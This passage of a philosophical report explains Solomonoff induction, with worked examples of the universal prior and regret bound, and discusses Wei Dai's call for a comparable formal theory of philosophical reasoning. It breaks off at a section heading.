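# Solomonoff induction as a model for a formal theory of philosophical reasoning

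## How Solomonoff induction works

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical definition of ideal prediction. It is a fixed rule that turns any record of past data into probabilities for what comes next, and it has been proven to predict almost as well as any computable method. Philosophical reasoning has no such definition, and this report is about whether it could have one. The answer depends on what the definition of ideal prediction consists of, which this section explains.

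Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction of a sequence of symbols using a universal prior over all computable hypotheses, and each of these terms has an exact meaning. It is named after Ray Solomonoff (1926–2009), an American who trained in physics and published the idea in 1964.

### Sequences, machines, hypotheses

Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29 will eventually answer 47, because each number is the sum of the two before it. This is an example of sequence prediction, but a careful predictor would spread probability over the possible continuations rather than be certain of 47, since some odder rule might fit the numbers so far and then diverge. The standard setting uses only two symbols. In the critical survey *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) defines a predictor as a rule that takes any finite sequence of 0s and 1s and returns a probability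 for each of the two possible next symbols.

Many kinds of problem can be expressed as sequence prediction. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a defence of the method for general readers, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that every inductive problem, including classification and curve fitting, can be recast this way. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats everything a person has ever seen or heard as a single sequence. The probability that Canada will invade the United States then becomes the probability that the sequence will soon continue with the sight of a headline announcing the invasion. Nobody proposes to calculate this probability, but the encoding gives a vague question about the world a definite place in the formalism.

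Something is computable if a Turing machine can work it out. Alan Turing described this imaginary machine in 1936. It has an endless tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what the head does next. The Church–Turing thesis holds that whatever a person could work out by following a fixed procedure, some Turing machine could work out too. This is not a theorem, but every serious attempt to define "fixed procedure" has led to the same class of problems. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can do what any other Turing machine would do if given a coded description of it. An ordinary computer is a universal machine (ignoring its finite memory), and the coded description is a program. Measuring a program's length requires choosing a particular universal machine, in effect a programming language, which is called the reference machine.

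A hypothesis, in this setting, is a computable rule that assigns a probability to every possible finite sequence of data. Write μ for such a rule and μ(x) for the probability it gives to the sequence x. The rule has to satisfy two conditions:

μ(empty sequence) = 1

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), for every finite sequence x

The second condition only requires that the probabilities of the two ways x could continue add up to the probability of x. Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a computable measure. One example is the fair coin, which gives every sequence of length n the probability 2^(−n). Another is "all ones", which gives probability 1 to any sequence made up only of ones and 0 to every other sequence.

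A hypothesis can itself learn from the data. For example, Laplace's rule of succession says that after M ones and N zeros, the next symbol has a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of being a one. Before any data, it gives 1 a probability of 1/2, so the sequence 11 has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and 10 has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The formalism doesn't distinguish between treating this rule as a claim about the world (there is a coin of unknown bias) and treating it as a method for making predictions, and one speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue complains about this. But it helps the theorems, because any computable way of making predictions counts as a hypothesis. The full list therefore contains a program that predicts as some brilliant mathematician would, provided a computer could in principle simulate the mathematician.

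### Weights and the mixture

A Bayesian reasoner needs a prior, meaning a weight for each hypothesis before any data arrive. Bayesian theory on its own leaves both the list of hypotheses and the weights to the user. Solomonoff induction fills in both blanks: the list is all the computable hypotheses, and a hypothesis whose shortest program on the reference machine is ℓ bits long gets the weight

w = 2^(−ℓ)

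so that each extra bit of program halves the weight. This is the universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter read it as a treaty between two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and here no computable hypothesis has weight zero. William of Ockham's razor favours the simpler theory, and here simpler means shorter to program.

Weights that add up to more than 1 can't be probabilities. If "0", "1" and "01" were all valid programs, for example, their weights would add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4. The usual solution is to require that no program be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

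Now average. Number the hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, with weights w(1), w(2), w(3). The mixture, which the literature writes with the Greek letter ξ (xi), gives a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σᵢ w(i) μᵢ(x)

The factor μᵢ(x) is the likelihood, the probability that hypothesis i gives to the data actually observed. To predict the next symbol, divide:

ξ(1 | x) = ξ(x1) / ξ(x)

This is the probability that the next symbol is 1, given that the data so far are x. Nothing else happens in Solomonoff induction; those two lines are the whole method. (That the infinite sum is beyond any computer is a separate trouble.)

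Bayes' rule sits inside the division. After the data x, the updated weight of hypothesis i is

w(i | x) = w(i) μᵢ(x) / ξ(x)

and the prediction ξ(1 | x) is the average of what all the hypotheses predict, each counted by its updated weight. A hypothesis gains weight when it gave the latest symbol a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight when it gave a lower one. At no point does the method choose a winner.

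### Three hypotheses by hand

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three are enough to see how it behaves. Suppose the reference machine happens to allow these programs:

| Hypothesis | Program | Length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | 00 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| Fair coin | 010 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
| Alternating, starting with 1 | 0110 | 4 bits | 1/16 |

None of the three codes is the beginning of another, as the rule requires. Their weights add up to 7/16, and the remaining 9/16 would belong to programs that the example leaves out. We can treat those programs as having failed at the first symbol.

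The data are 10101010. "All ones" gives the first symbol probability 1 and the second probability 0, so its likelihood is 0 from then on, and no later evidence can bring it back. The fair coin gives the eight symbols a probability of 1/256. "Alternating" gives them probability 1. Multiplying weights by likelihoods:

fair coin: 1/8 × 1/256 = 1/2048

alternating: 1/16 × 1 = 128/2048

The odds of the alternating hypothesis over the coin hypothesis have therefore risen from 1 to 2 to 128 to 1. The alternating hypothesis gives the next symbol probability 1 of being a 1, and the coin hypothesis gives it probability 1/2, so the mixture predicts a 1 with probability (128 × 1 + 1 × 1/2)/129, or about 0.996.

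The table below follows the mixture symbol by symbol. Its last column counts log loss, the standard penalty in this field. If a predictor gave probability p to the symbol that then occurred, its loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, two bits if p was 1/4, and infinite if the predictor was certain of the wrong symbol.

| Data so far | ξ(data) | Probability given to the latest symbol | Total loss in bits |
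|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.375 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 3/32 | 0.250 | 3.42 |
| 101 | 5/64 | 0.833 | 3.68 |
| 1010 | 9/128 | 0.900 | 3.83 |
| 10101 | 17/256 | 0.944 | 3.91 |
| 101010 | 33/512 | 0.971 | 3.96 |
| 1010101 | 65/1024 | 0.985 | 3.98 |
| 10101010 | 129/2048 | 0.992 | 3.99 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the first two symbols. The second adds the most because it is a zero, and the mixture had put most of its weight on the shortest program, "all ones". The total loss then approaches 4 bits but never exceeds it, however long the alternation lasts, because the program for "alternating" is 4 bits long.

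### Dominance and the regret bound

The reason takes one line. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x), for every hypothesis i and every sequence x

The mixture gives every sequence at least the probability that any one of its hypotheses gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's starting weight. This property is called dominance.

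Turning this into a statement about predictive success takes one more step. The mixture's total loss on a sequence is the sum of its losses on the separate symbols. Each of those is the negative logarithm of a ratio such as ξ(101)/ξ(10), and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the ratios, in which everything cancels except the last numerator. So the total loss on x is simply −log₂ ξ(x), and likewise the total loss of hypothesis i, used as a predictor by itself, is −log₂ μᵢ(x). Regret is how much worse a predictor's total score is than that of a rival predictor on the same data. For the mixture against hypothesis i:

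regret = −log₂ ξ(x) − (−log₂ μᵢ(x)) = log₂ [μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [1/w(i)] = −log₂ w(i)

With the universal prior, −log₂ w(i) is the length of program i in bits. So on any data sequence, however long, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program.

In the example, "alternating" has a 4-bit program and zero loss on 10101010. The mixture lost 3.99 bits, so its regret is 3.99 bits, just under the bound of 4. (Rescaling the three weights to sum to 1 lowers the regret to 2.80 and the bound to 2.81, leaving the gap between them unchanged.) On a less regular sequence, 10110100, "all ones" is ruled out at the second symbol and "alternating" at the fourth. Only the coin's term survives, so the mixture assigns the sequence probability 1/8 × 1/256, a total loss of 11 bits. The coin lost 8 bits, so the regret is 3 bits, exactly the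 length of the coin's program, which shows that the bound cannot be tightened.

The bound holds for every sequence, with no assumption about where the data came from. It also stays constant as the sequence grows, so a 4-bit bound allows an average of half a bit per symbol over eight symbols, but only 0.000004 bits per symbol over a million. Yudkowsky's dialogue gives the example of a baby whose innate wiring amounts to a 75-megabyte program, including everything evolution has built in about faces, gravity and snakes. The mixture does not favor any of this knowledge at first, yet over a lifetime of sensory data the baby can out-predict it by at most 75 megabytes in total. Each time the mixture gives what happens half the probability that the baby gave it, that uses up one bit of the total.

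Seventy-five megabytes is 600 million bits, though, and the constant can be enormous compared with the available data. The mixture also includes the fair coin, which in the example is enough to keep the loss on n symbols to at most n + 3 bits. A long program therefore doesn't tighten the bound until it has saved more bits on the data than it takes to write down. When the record is short and the rival is complicated, the theorem still holds but guarantees very little.

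The derivation also doesn't use the rule that shorter programs get more weight. Any weighting that gives every hypothesis a positive weight satisfies the same inequality, with different constants. Sterkenburg uses this point to argue against people who see Solomonoff induction as a proof of Ockham's razor. He argues that the method works because of dominance, and that it isn't clear what simplicity adds. He seems right about the theorem. The program lengths do determine the size of each constant, but that size depends on the reference machine.

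Having a complete list of hypotheses matters much more. If the three-hypothesis mixture is given the sequence 110110110, "alternating" fails at the second symbol and "all ones" fails at the third. Only the coin hypothesis remains, and it assigns probability one half to each next symbol forever, although the repeating pattern 110 is easy to see. Dominance still holds, but only relative to these three weak hypotheses. The guarantee is useful for the full mixture because that mixture includes all computable hypotheses.

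### Reliability and optimality

The regret bound compares predictors with one another. A different theorem concerns the truth. Suppose that one of the hypotheses, μ, really does generate the data, perhaps with randomness in it, like a loaded die. Then with probability 1 (according to μ itself) the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol converge on the true ones:

ξ(next symbol | data so far) − μ(next symbol | data so far) → 0

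Sterkenburg derives this from dominance and a 1962 theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Roughly, if a predictor gives positive probability to everything that has positive true probability, its predictions about the future will eventually agree with the true probabilities.

When μ is deterministic, the bound on the mixture's total loss also shows how fast its predictions converge. If the mixture gives the true next symbol probability p, it gives wrong symbols probability 1 − p, which is never larger than −ln p, the loss on that symbol in natural-log units. Summed over all time, the probability given to wrong symbols therefore can't exceed the total loss, which is at most ln(1/w). For "alternating", this bound is ln 16, or about 2.77, and the sum in the worked example, continued forever, is about 1.76. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so the probability the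 mixture gives to the true next symbol approaches 1. The mixture also loses at least one bit each time it gives the true symbol a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most as many times as there are bits in the shortest program for the sequence.

For random sources, Rathmanner and Hutter report a similar bound. They measure the gap between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones by the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero only when the two agree. The expected total of this gap over all time is at most ln(1/w). The bound on future errors depends on how complicated the source is *given the data so far*, so it can become small even when the initial bound is large. For example, a source that repeats one complicated picture might need a million-bit program, so the initial bound would allow something like a million bits' worth of error. After the picture has appeared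 once, the remaining complexity is tiny, because the program only has to copy it.

Solomonoff induction has two kinds of guarantee that are easily confused. The convergence theorem shows that it is reliable, meaning that it converges on the truth if the truth is in the class considered. This guarantee depends on an assumption about nature, that some computable hypothesis generates the data. The regret bound shows that it is optimal, meaning that it does nearly as well as any rival method in the class, whatever the truth is. The only assumption needed here is a restriction on which rivals count.

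A coin with an uncomputable bias shows the difference between the reliability theorem and the regret bound. Most real numbers between 0 and 1 are uncomputable, meaning that no program can print out their digits. A coin with such a bias corresponds to no hypothesis on the list, so the reliability theorem does not cover this case. The regret bound still applies, because Laplace's rule is computable. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, which is small because the rule is short, and the rule's estimate approaches the observed frequency whatever the bias may be. Rathmanner and Hutter prove a general version: the mixture's expected performance is worse than that of almost any conventional Bayesian method by at most a constant, even in worlds that no computable hypothesis describes.

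Sterkenburg thinks optimality is a better philosophical aim than universal reliability, because claiming universal reliability requires assuming that nature only produces computable patterns, which is itself a large inductive assumption. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature isn't, so far as he knows, hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians. Human methods plausibly are subject to those restrictions, though, so being as good as any computable predictor may be as much as anyone could sensibly want. This argument resembles one by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who granted that nobody can show induction will succeed and tried to show instead that it succeeds if any method does.

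The match isn't perfect, for two reasons. First, Sterkenburg notes that the mixture doesn't always converge on the right answers for a particular sequence when some computable predictor does, so the guarantee has to be about total loss. The second, more awkward reason is that the mixture over all computable predictors isn't itself computable, so it isn't in the class in which it was supposed to be the best method.

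### What Solomonoff and Levin each did

*A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposes four models of prediction. One of them assigns a sequence of symbols a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. Solomonoff acknowledges in the abstract that the paper has few rigorous results, and says that it informally discusses how far the models depend on the choice of machine and how they compare with other methods of induction. According to Sterkenburg, another of the four models was exactly the mixture over computable measures, and Solomonoff saw that it was not computable. Solomonoff published a proof of convergence for random sources in 1978.

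Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, developed the rigorous framework around 1970. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and nothing else, because some candidate programs eventually run for ever without producing another symbol, and there's no general way to tell in advance which ones will. Levin therefore included these programs too. Each corresponds to a semi-measure, a rule for which μ(x0) + μ(x1) can be less than μ(x), where the missing probability is the chance that no further symbol ever comes. A program can list this larger class, the dominance argument still works, and the mixture over the class belongs to the class itself.

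Levin's framework also makes sense of the random-program picture. Feed the reference machine an endless string of coin flips as its input. The probability that its output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x

where "minimal" means that no shorter opening stretch of p would already do the job. The exponent is just the chance of flipping that particular program. There is no list of hypotheses in this formula and no prior over them, only a machine and noise, and yet M agrees with the mixture up to a constant factor.

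The toy example shows why. On its imaginary reference machine, 0110 makes the machine print 10101010 and so on endlessly. The fair coin's code, 010, can work as an instruction to copy the rest of the input straight to the output, so that random input gives random output. Exactly two minimal programs in the example then produce output beginning 10101010: the 4-bit 0110, and the 11-bit program consisting of 010 followed by those eight symbols. Their contributions sum to 2^(−4) + 2^(−11) = 129/2048, the figure in the last row of the table. A probabilistic hypothesis in the mixture becomes a family of deterministic programs, one for each possible outcome of its randomness. Rathmanner and Hutter find it striking that a machine fed pure noise, with every input equally likely, is more likely to produce simple outputs, and they offer this as a justification for Ockham's razor. Sterkenburg replies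 that one can write the same class of mixtures using almost any other computable source of noise, and that they then lose their neat interpretation in terms of program length.

According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff's papers drew little notice until Kolmogorov, who had reached similar ideas independently, began citing them in 1968. The length of the shortest program for an object is nevertheless called its Kolmogorov complexity.

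### Why advocates think this answers the problem of induction

Hume's problem of induction is to explain what entitles anyone to draw conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. Rathmanner and Hutter say that Solomonoff solved the problem of inductive reasoning in the same or a similar sense as classical logic solves the problem of deductive reasoning. In their analogy, the axioms of probability correspond to the axioms of logic, Bayes' rule to the rules of inference, and the universal prior to set theory, the one system in which all of mathematics can be formulated.

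Their strongest evidence is a set of old puzzles that trouble other Bayesian methods. One is how to confirm general laws. Suppose there are a million ravens, and we start by spreading belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ones. After we see a thousand ravens, all black, the probability that all million are black is about (1000 + 1)/(1,000,000 + 1), or 0.1%. The figure is absurdly low, because an even spread over a continuum gives no weight to any single exact proportion, including 100%. The universal prior does give weight to "all ravens are black", since a short program can express it. In the toy mixture, eight ones in a row would leave "all ones" ahead of the coin by 512 to 1. The full mixture also includes competitors such as "ones up to the millionth place, then a zero". Round numbers take fewer bits to specify, so the probability of a surprise is slightly higher after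 a round number of cases than after a less round number of similar size. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this and point out that the increases are tiny.

Ordinary Bayesian updating has no rule for a theory that someone invents after the evidence is in, because the theory had no prior. Solomonoff induction gives every computable theory a prior from the start, and a theory patched to fit known facts has a long program and a correspondingly small weight.

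Solomonoff induction answers Hume's own question less directly. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the usual reply to him, that nature is uniform, itself needs inductive support. They claim that the theorems don't need this assumption, because a future wildly unlike the past is reflected in a larger term in the bound on future errors. That's fair, but a large enough term makes the bound worthless, and trying to find out whether the term is large raises Hume's problem again. Sterkenburg adds that every method one could actually run has to make restrictive assumptions. It seems best to credit the advocates with an exact account of good inductive reasoning, and to leave open whether anyone has a right to expect it to succeed.

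Yudkowsky's dialogue uses chess to argue that an exact account is still worth having. Edgar Allan Poe argued that no automaton could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching every line of play to its end. No computer could carry out that search, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 47 years later, but Shannon, unlike Poe, understood the task. Shannon's procedure would at least finish, since chess is finite, whereas the mixture's sum never ends. On this view, nobody yet understands a problem that nobody could solve even with unlimited computing power, and Solomonoff's definition moved prediction out of that category.

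## The proposal to do the same for philosophy

Solomonoff described how to make predictions with a computer of unlimited speed and memory, but nobody can yet say what program would let such a computer answer philosophical questions, such as whether there are objective moral truths. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, has been writing about this gap since 2010.

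### How Dai arrived at the question

Dai reached this proposal through Solomonoff induction. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalls discovering the philosophy of science at about 15, then Bayesian probability and the universal prior at about 20. Together, these last two seemed to him "an elegant solution to the philosophy of science". Some puzzles remained about copying, forgetting and indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who or where one is rather than about what the world contains. For example, if somebody makes a perfect copy of you while you sleep, you could know every fact about the procedure and still not know, on waking, whether you are the original or the copy.

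Dai then asked where probability theory itself comes from and, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, traced it to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theory also proved hard to finish. At 35 he asked where it comes from and decided it seemed to come from philosophers trying to do philosophy, which led him to metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning works. He estimates that each of these steps left behind 90 to 99% of those who had come that far.

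In an early result, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), Dai worried that nobody could build a trustworthy AI without either solving most of the open problems in philosophy or working out how people do philosophy and programming the AI to do it. The second route seemed slightly easier to him. He was also puzzled that people are better at philosophy than one would expect. His evidence is the history of probability. People began with no concept of it, then learned to calculate expected values in gambles, then developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the universal prior, and then came to suspect that the last two are wrong or incomplete. Evolution can't have selected for this ability directly, since it would not have helped foragers. Dai offers three possible explanations: that nearly all possible minds have the ability, that it is a side effect of selection for something else,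 or that humans were lucky.

He couldn't tell which is right, but the answer matters to anyone who wants a definition. If nearly every capable mind can do philosophy, there is probably some common structure to capture, as there was with computation. If the ability is a fluke of one species, a definition might only describe human habits. Dai saw signs of both. The facts about rational choice don't seem to depend on anything specifically human, but in ethics it is hard to do better than point to a mass of computation particular to human minds. He hoped such questions would be a starting point for "understanding and mechanizing the process of philosophy".

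Probability is a favorable example, however. One reader replied that a philosophical question stops being philosophy as soon as it gets a definitive answer, because the subject then becomes mathematics or science. If that is true by definition, a formal theory of philosophy is a contradiction in terms. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) offers material for an answer. He describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. He thinks it sometimes works, but so slowly that its best use is to find faster methods. Philosophers did this when they worked on the method of science instead of trying to solve scientific problems one by one, and again when they developed logic for mathematics and decision theory for choices. On this account, metaphilosophy is the attempt to describe the process that produced these subjects, and that process remains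 part of philosophy even after the subjects separate from it.

### What it would mean to understand philosophy

In the discussion of the 2019 essay, a commenter doubted that anyone could know they had solved metaphilosophy. The commenter suggested building successively better models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against examples of human reasoning not used to build them. Dai objected that every model could fail on classes of philosophical problems that nobody would test for, because nobody has yet realised they exist. He hoped instead for an understanding of what we are really doing, or should be doing, when we "do philosophy" that is at least as good as our understanding of "doing math" or "doing science".

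A theory of what philosophers are "really doing" is quite different from a theory of what they "should be doing." An accurate account of how philosophers reason would be psychology, and would include their mistakes. Solomonoff induction is a theory of how one should reason. No scientist has ever reasoned by summing over all programs, and the definition is useful as a standard that real reasoners fall short of.

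Dai also sketched how philosophical reasoning works in practice, and the sketch doesn't look much like Solomonoff induction. It has three parts:

- people propose new ideas and arguments;
- they evaluate the ones they have;
- and in doing both they change some hidden state of mind, which affects what they propose and how they evaluate it next time.

Solomonoff induction evaluates hypotheses by arithmetic, and its updated weights could count as a changing state. But it never proposes new hypotheses, because it includes every hypothesis from the start. Whether that is a merit or a defect in a model of philosophy depends on whether anyone can list every philosophical hypothesis in advance.

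### The comparison of April 2026

Dai's sharpest statement is a comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post of 20 April 2026. Williamson, a former Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. In his view, it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. It advances through the small contributions of thousands of researchers, some great and some mediocre, and its methods are not starkly different from those used elsewhere. The post concludes that, if Williamson is right, AI systems able to automate the natural and formal sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. It tentatively considers Dai more likely to be right than Williamson, and quotes Dai's 2023 remark that it would be suspicious if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for science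 and philosophy.

Dai replied that we have Solomonoff induction as a formalization of science, and logic and set theory as a formalization of mathematics. Both are "very far from perfect", he wrote, "but there's nothing even remotely like them for philosophy". He thinks people have been able to formalize science and mathematics, make faster progress in them, and build AI systems that are better at them because we understand the nature of both much better than the nature of philosophy. He asked why, if philosophy is just another science, our understanding of it lags so far behind.

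Williamson usually argues against an alleged difference between philosophy and science by trying to show that it misdescribes philosophy, that it misdescribes the other sciences, or that it doesn't amount to much. Nobody seems to dispute what Dai says about philosophy, but his description of the sciences is more open to question. Solomonoff induction formalizes prediction from existing data, but not the choice of experiments or the building of instruments. Logic and set theory define what counts as a proof, but mathematicians still have to find the proofs. Physicists also worked without any such formalism for nearly three centuries, from Newton's *Principia* to Solomonoff's 1964 paper, so a subject can be a science without one. Dai's point survives these objections because he treats formalization as a sign that people understand a method, and it is hard to deny that philosophy lacks that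 sign.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks. Williamson counts mathematics as a science, and on Dai's own list mathematics has a different formalization from empirical science. Philosophy could therefore be a science in Williamson's sense and still need its own formal theory. According to the summary in *Must Do “Must Do Better” Better* (2025), Williamson also recommends that philosophers build formal models where they can, so that their theories make predictions that others can test. Each of these models would cover a particular subject, such as knowledge or vagueness, whereas Dai wants a model of the reasoning used to produce and judge them.

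Dai's phrase "very far from perfect" has a concrete basis. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* includes an argument based on Berry's paradox, the puzzle about "the smallest number not describable in under twelve words". For any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, let x be the smallest number to which P gives less than some tiny probability. That sentence describes x in a few words, so a universal distribution, which favours whatever has a short description, should give x more probability than P does. P therefore isn't universal, and since P could be any distribution, none is. Solomonoff's mixture escapes this argument only because it counts nothing but programs as descriptions, and no program can calculate the mixture in order to find x. People can still understand the description, so even the model that philosophers would be copying may leave out some of what humans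 mean by a simple hypothesis.

### How strong is the claim?

Three claims of very different strength are easy to confuse here. The strongest is that Solomonoff induction already covers philosophy. A more moderate claim is that philosophy needs its own definition of the same form. The weakest is that Solomonoff induction is only an example of a successful formal theory, and that a formal theory of philosophy might share none of its components.

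Alex Zhu comes closest to the boldest claim. *My take on agent foundations* (2018) discusses the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies idealized reasoners and agents mathematically. Zhu thinks this work aims to formally specify "metaphilosophical competence", which would be an advance like the formal definition of a proof in the philosophy of mathematics. Such a specification would let people ask precisely whether a reasoning process has some desirable property, such as never getting permanently stuck in an error, even if the process is a neural network that nobody can understand.

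Dai replied that Zhu was using the word differently. He said MIRI's researchers were doing philosophy on particular subjects such as decision theory, and the results might improve an AI's general rationality. But even if they solved every problem on their agenda, they wouldn't know how to create an AI that was good at philosophy. Zhu suspected there is no sharp line between rationality and philosophical competence, since philosophy is a special case of science in which the data are our intuitions. He said a sufficiently rational AI wouldn't get confused by philosophy as people do. Dai found this plausible but wasn't convinced, and asked where good intuitions come from.

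If Zhu is right and Solomonoff induction is the right account of science, it would seem to be the right account of philosophy too. Neither Zhu nor Rathmanner and Hutter draw that conclusion. Zhu's main example is a different formalism, logical induction, which is a computable method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or refuted. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that Solomonoff solved the problem of induction, but solving a philosophical problem is different from formalizing the reasoning by which people recognise the problem and decide to accept a solution. Solomonoff used such reasoning to arrive at his definition, but nothing in the mixture represents it.

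*Try to solve metaphilosophy*, written in answer to a December 2020 question, credits the idea largely to Dai and bases the moderate claim on this omission. It starts from AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and chooses those with the best expected reward. Models like this arguably capture many key aspects of human reasoning and action, but not the inclination to ask what reasoning is or the desire for good models in the first place. It proposes looking for a model that could be argued to do philosophy in addition to planning and reasoning. In his prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis also wants a definition of philosophy itself and offers a tentative one. He wants it to give guidelines for reasoning well and a way to judge whether an attempt at philosophy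 succeeded, but he doesn't ask for anything built like Solomonoff's mixture.

The weakest claim fits Dai's writing better than the moderate one. Set theory has no prior and makes no predictions, so when he says that philosophy has nothing like set theory or Solomonoff induction, the comparison can only be about how well people understand each subject. He has also allowed that there may be no fully general method of solving problems. But he has sometimes sounded as if he holds the moderate claim. Some months before the 2026 comment, he challenged anyone who calls philosophy a science to come up with something like Solomonoff induction for it.

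Even the weakest claim assumes that there is something to understand. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, but still thought it worth checking for something deep and universal, as people had found with computation. Dai agreed that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished that more people would study it. The comparison suggests that agreement between independent definitions of philosophical reasoning would be useful evidence, as it is for the Church–Turing thesis. There aren't yet enough serious attempts at a definition to see whether they agree.

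### What a successful analogy would provide

The moderate claim, that philosophy should have counterparts to the parts of Solomonoff's definition, is the one that can be checked part by part. There are three reasons to want these counterparts.

Solomonoff induction puts one prior over every candidate hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. A philosopher can compare only theories that people have already proposed, and has no principled way to reserve belief for the rest. A prior over all possible positions would reserve that belief automatically.

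Solomonoff induction also has a provable regret bound against every computable predictor, including those nobody has written down. This bears directly on Dai's fear of problems that nobody knows to test for. A comparable theorem in philosophy would give people a reason to trust a method without first checking its answers, which they usually cannot do.

Finally, it gives practical reasoners an ideal to approximate, as Shannon's procedure did for chess. In the discussion of Zhu's post, another commenter compared doing AI research without a theory of good reasoning to building a rocket without calculus or orbital mechanics.

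To deliver all this, a theory of philosophy would need something in each of five places:

| Part | In Solomonoff induction | In philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Every computable rule that assigns probabilities to sequences | A list of the possible answers, or of the possible ways of finding them |
| Evidence | The symbols seen so far | Whatever counts for or against an answer |
| Prior | Half the weight for each extra bit of program | A reason to begin with more confidence in some answers than in others |
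| Guarantee | Total loss within a constant of any computable rival's | A score for philosophical reasoning, and a theorem about it |
| Approximation | Computable methods that fall short of an uncomputable ideal | A way for people or machines with limited time to get closer to the ideal |

In 2010 Dai also raised a difficulty that none of the five rows covers. He thought that a reasoner built on the universal prior could never realize that its prior was wrong, though human philosophers apparently can.

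## What the hypotheses would be

Solomonoff's mixture can use a hypothesis only if the hypothesis belongs to a countable class and assigns a probability to every possible finite run of data. A class is countable if its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on, even if the numbering never ends.

If the weights add up to at most 1, only countably many hypotheses can have a positive weight. At most ten can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most a thousand can have 1/1000 or more, and so on, so going through these stages in order numbers every hypothesis with a positive weight. A countable class can include every philosophical position that can be stated in a finite text, because there are only countably many such texts.

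Assigning the probabilities is much harder, because a hypothesis has to give one to every sequence, including those its inventor never considered. Platonism about numbers, for example, holds that numbers exist independently of minds and outside space and time, while nominalism denies that there are any such objects. Neither view assigns a probability to anything observable, so someone has to add assumptions that link each view to the data.

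Suppose we ask ten people whether there would still be infinitely many primes if no minds had ever existed, and eight say yes. Suppose we also add the same bridge to both views, that people judge such matters correctly 80% of the time. Each yes then has a probability of 0.8 under platonism and 0.2 under nominalism (in a version on which the right answer is no), so eight yeses and two noes favour platonism by a factor of 4^6, or 4096. But a nominalist can choose a different bridge, perhaps that talk of numbers is so useful that 80% of people would come to take it literally whether or not numbers exist. The factor then drops to 1. The answers can test the bridges, but they bear on whether numbers exist only through the bridges we chose.

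In Solomonoff's framework, a hypothesis is just the probabilities it assigns. Platonism with the reliable-judgement bridge and nominalism with the useful-talk bridge assign the same probabilities, so the mixture treats them as a single hypothesis. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this for science because, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only the predictions matter, not the models, but people who argue about numbers want the model. Wei Dai raises a similar puzzle in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asking what the method implies about whether we live in a creatorless universe that runs on physics.

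There are at least four things that could serve as hypotheses in a theory of philosophy, and they deal with this problem differently.

### Theories that fit judgements about cases

Philosophers often test a definition against imagined cases. For a long time the standard definition of knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. In a well-known case of the same type, a woman glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most people say she doesn't know the time.

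The problem of defining knowledge is easy to turn into sequence prediction. We can write each case as a string of symbols, followed by 1 if people call it knowledge and 0 if they don't. A definition of knowledge then predicts the verdicts, with some allowance for error so that one stray answer doesn't reduce its likelihood to zero. It also needs probabilities for which cases come up, but rival definitions can share these, so they cancel when we compare the definitions.

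The regret bound carries over unchanged to any computable theory of knowledge. But the program has to determine whether a belief in the story is *justified*, and almost all of its length would go on that, with only a few bits for the part that philosophers argue about. The most successful program would also model the people giving the verdicts, including their mistakes, which makes it psychology rather than a theory of knowledge. Many questions, including platonism, have no obvious supply of cases. A reader of Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* observed that philosophers generate many hypotheses but can refute few of them, except by finding an internal inconsistency, so the number of credible answers tends to grow.

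### Descriptions in a stronger language

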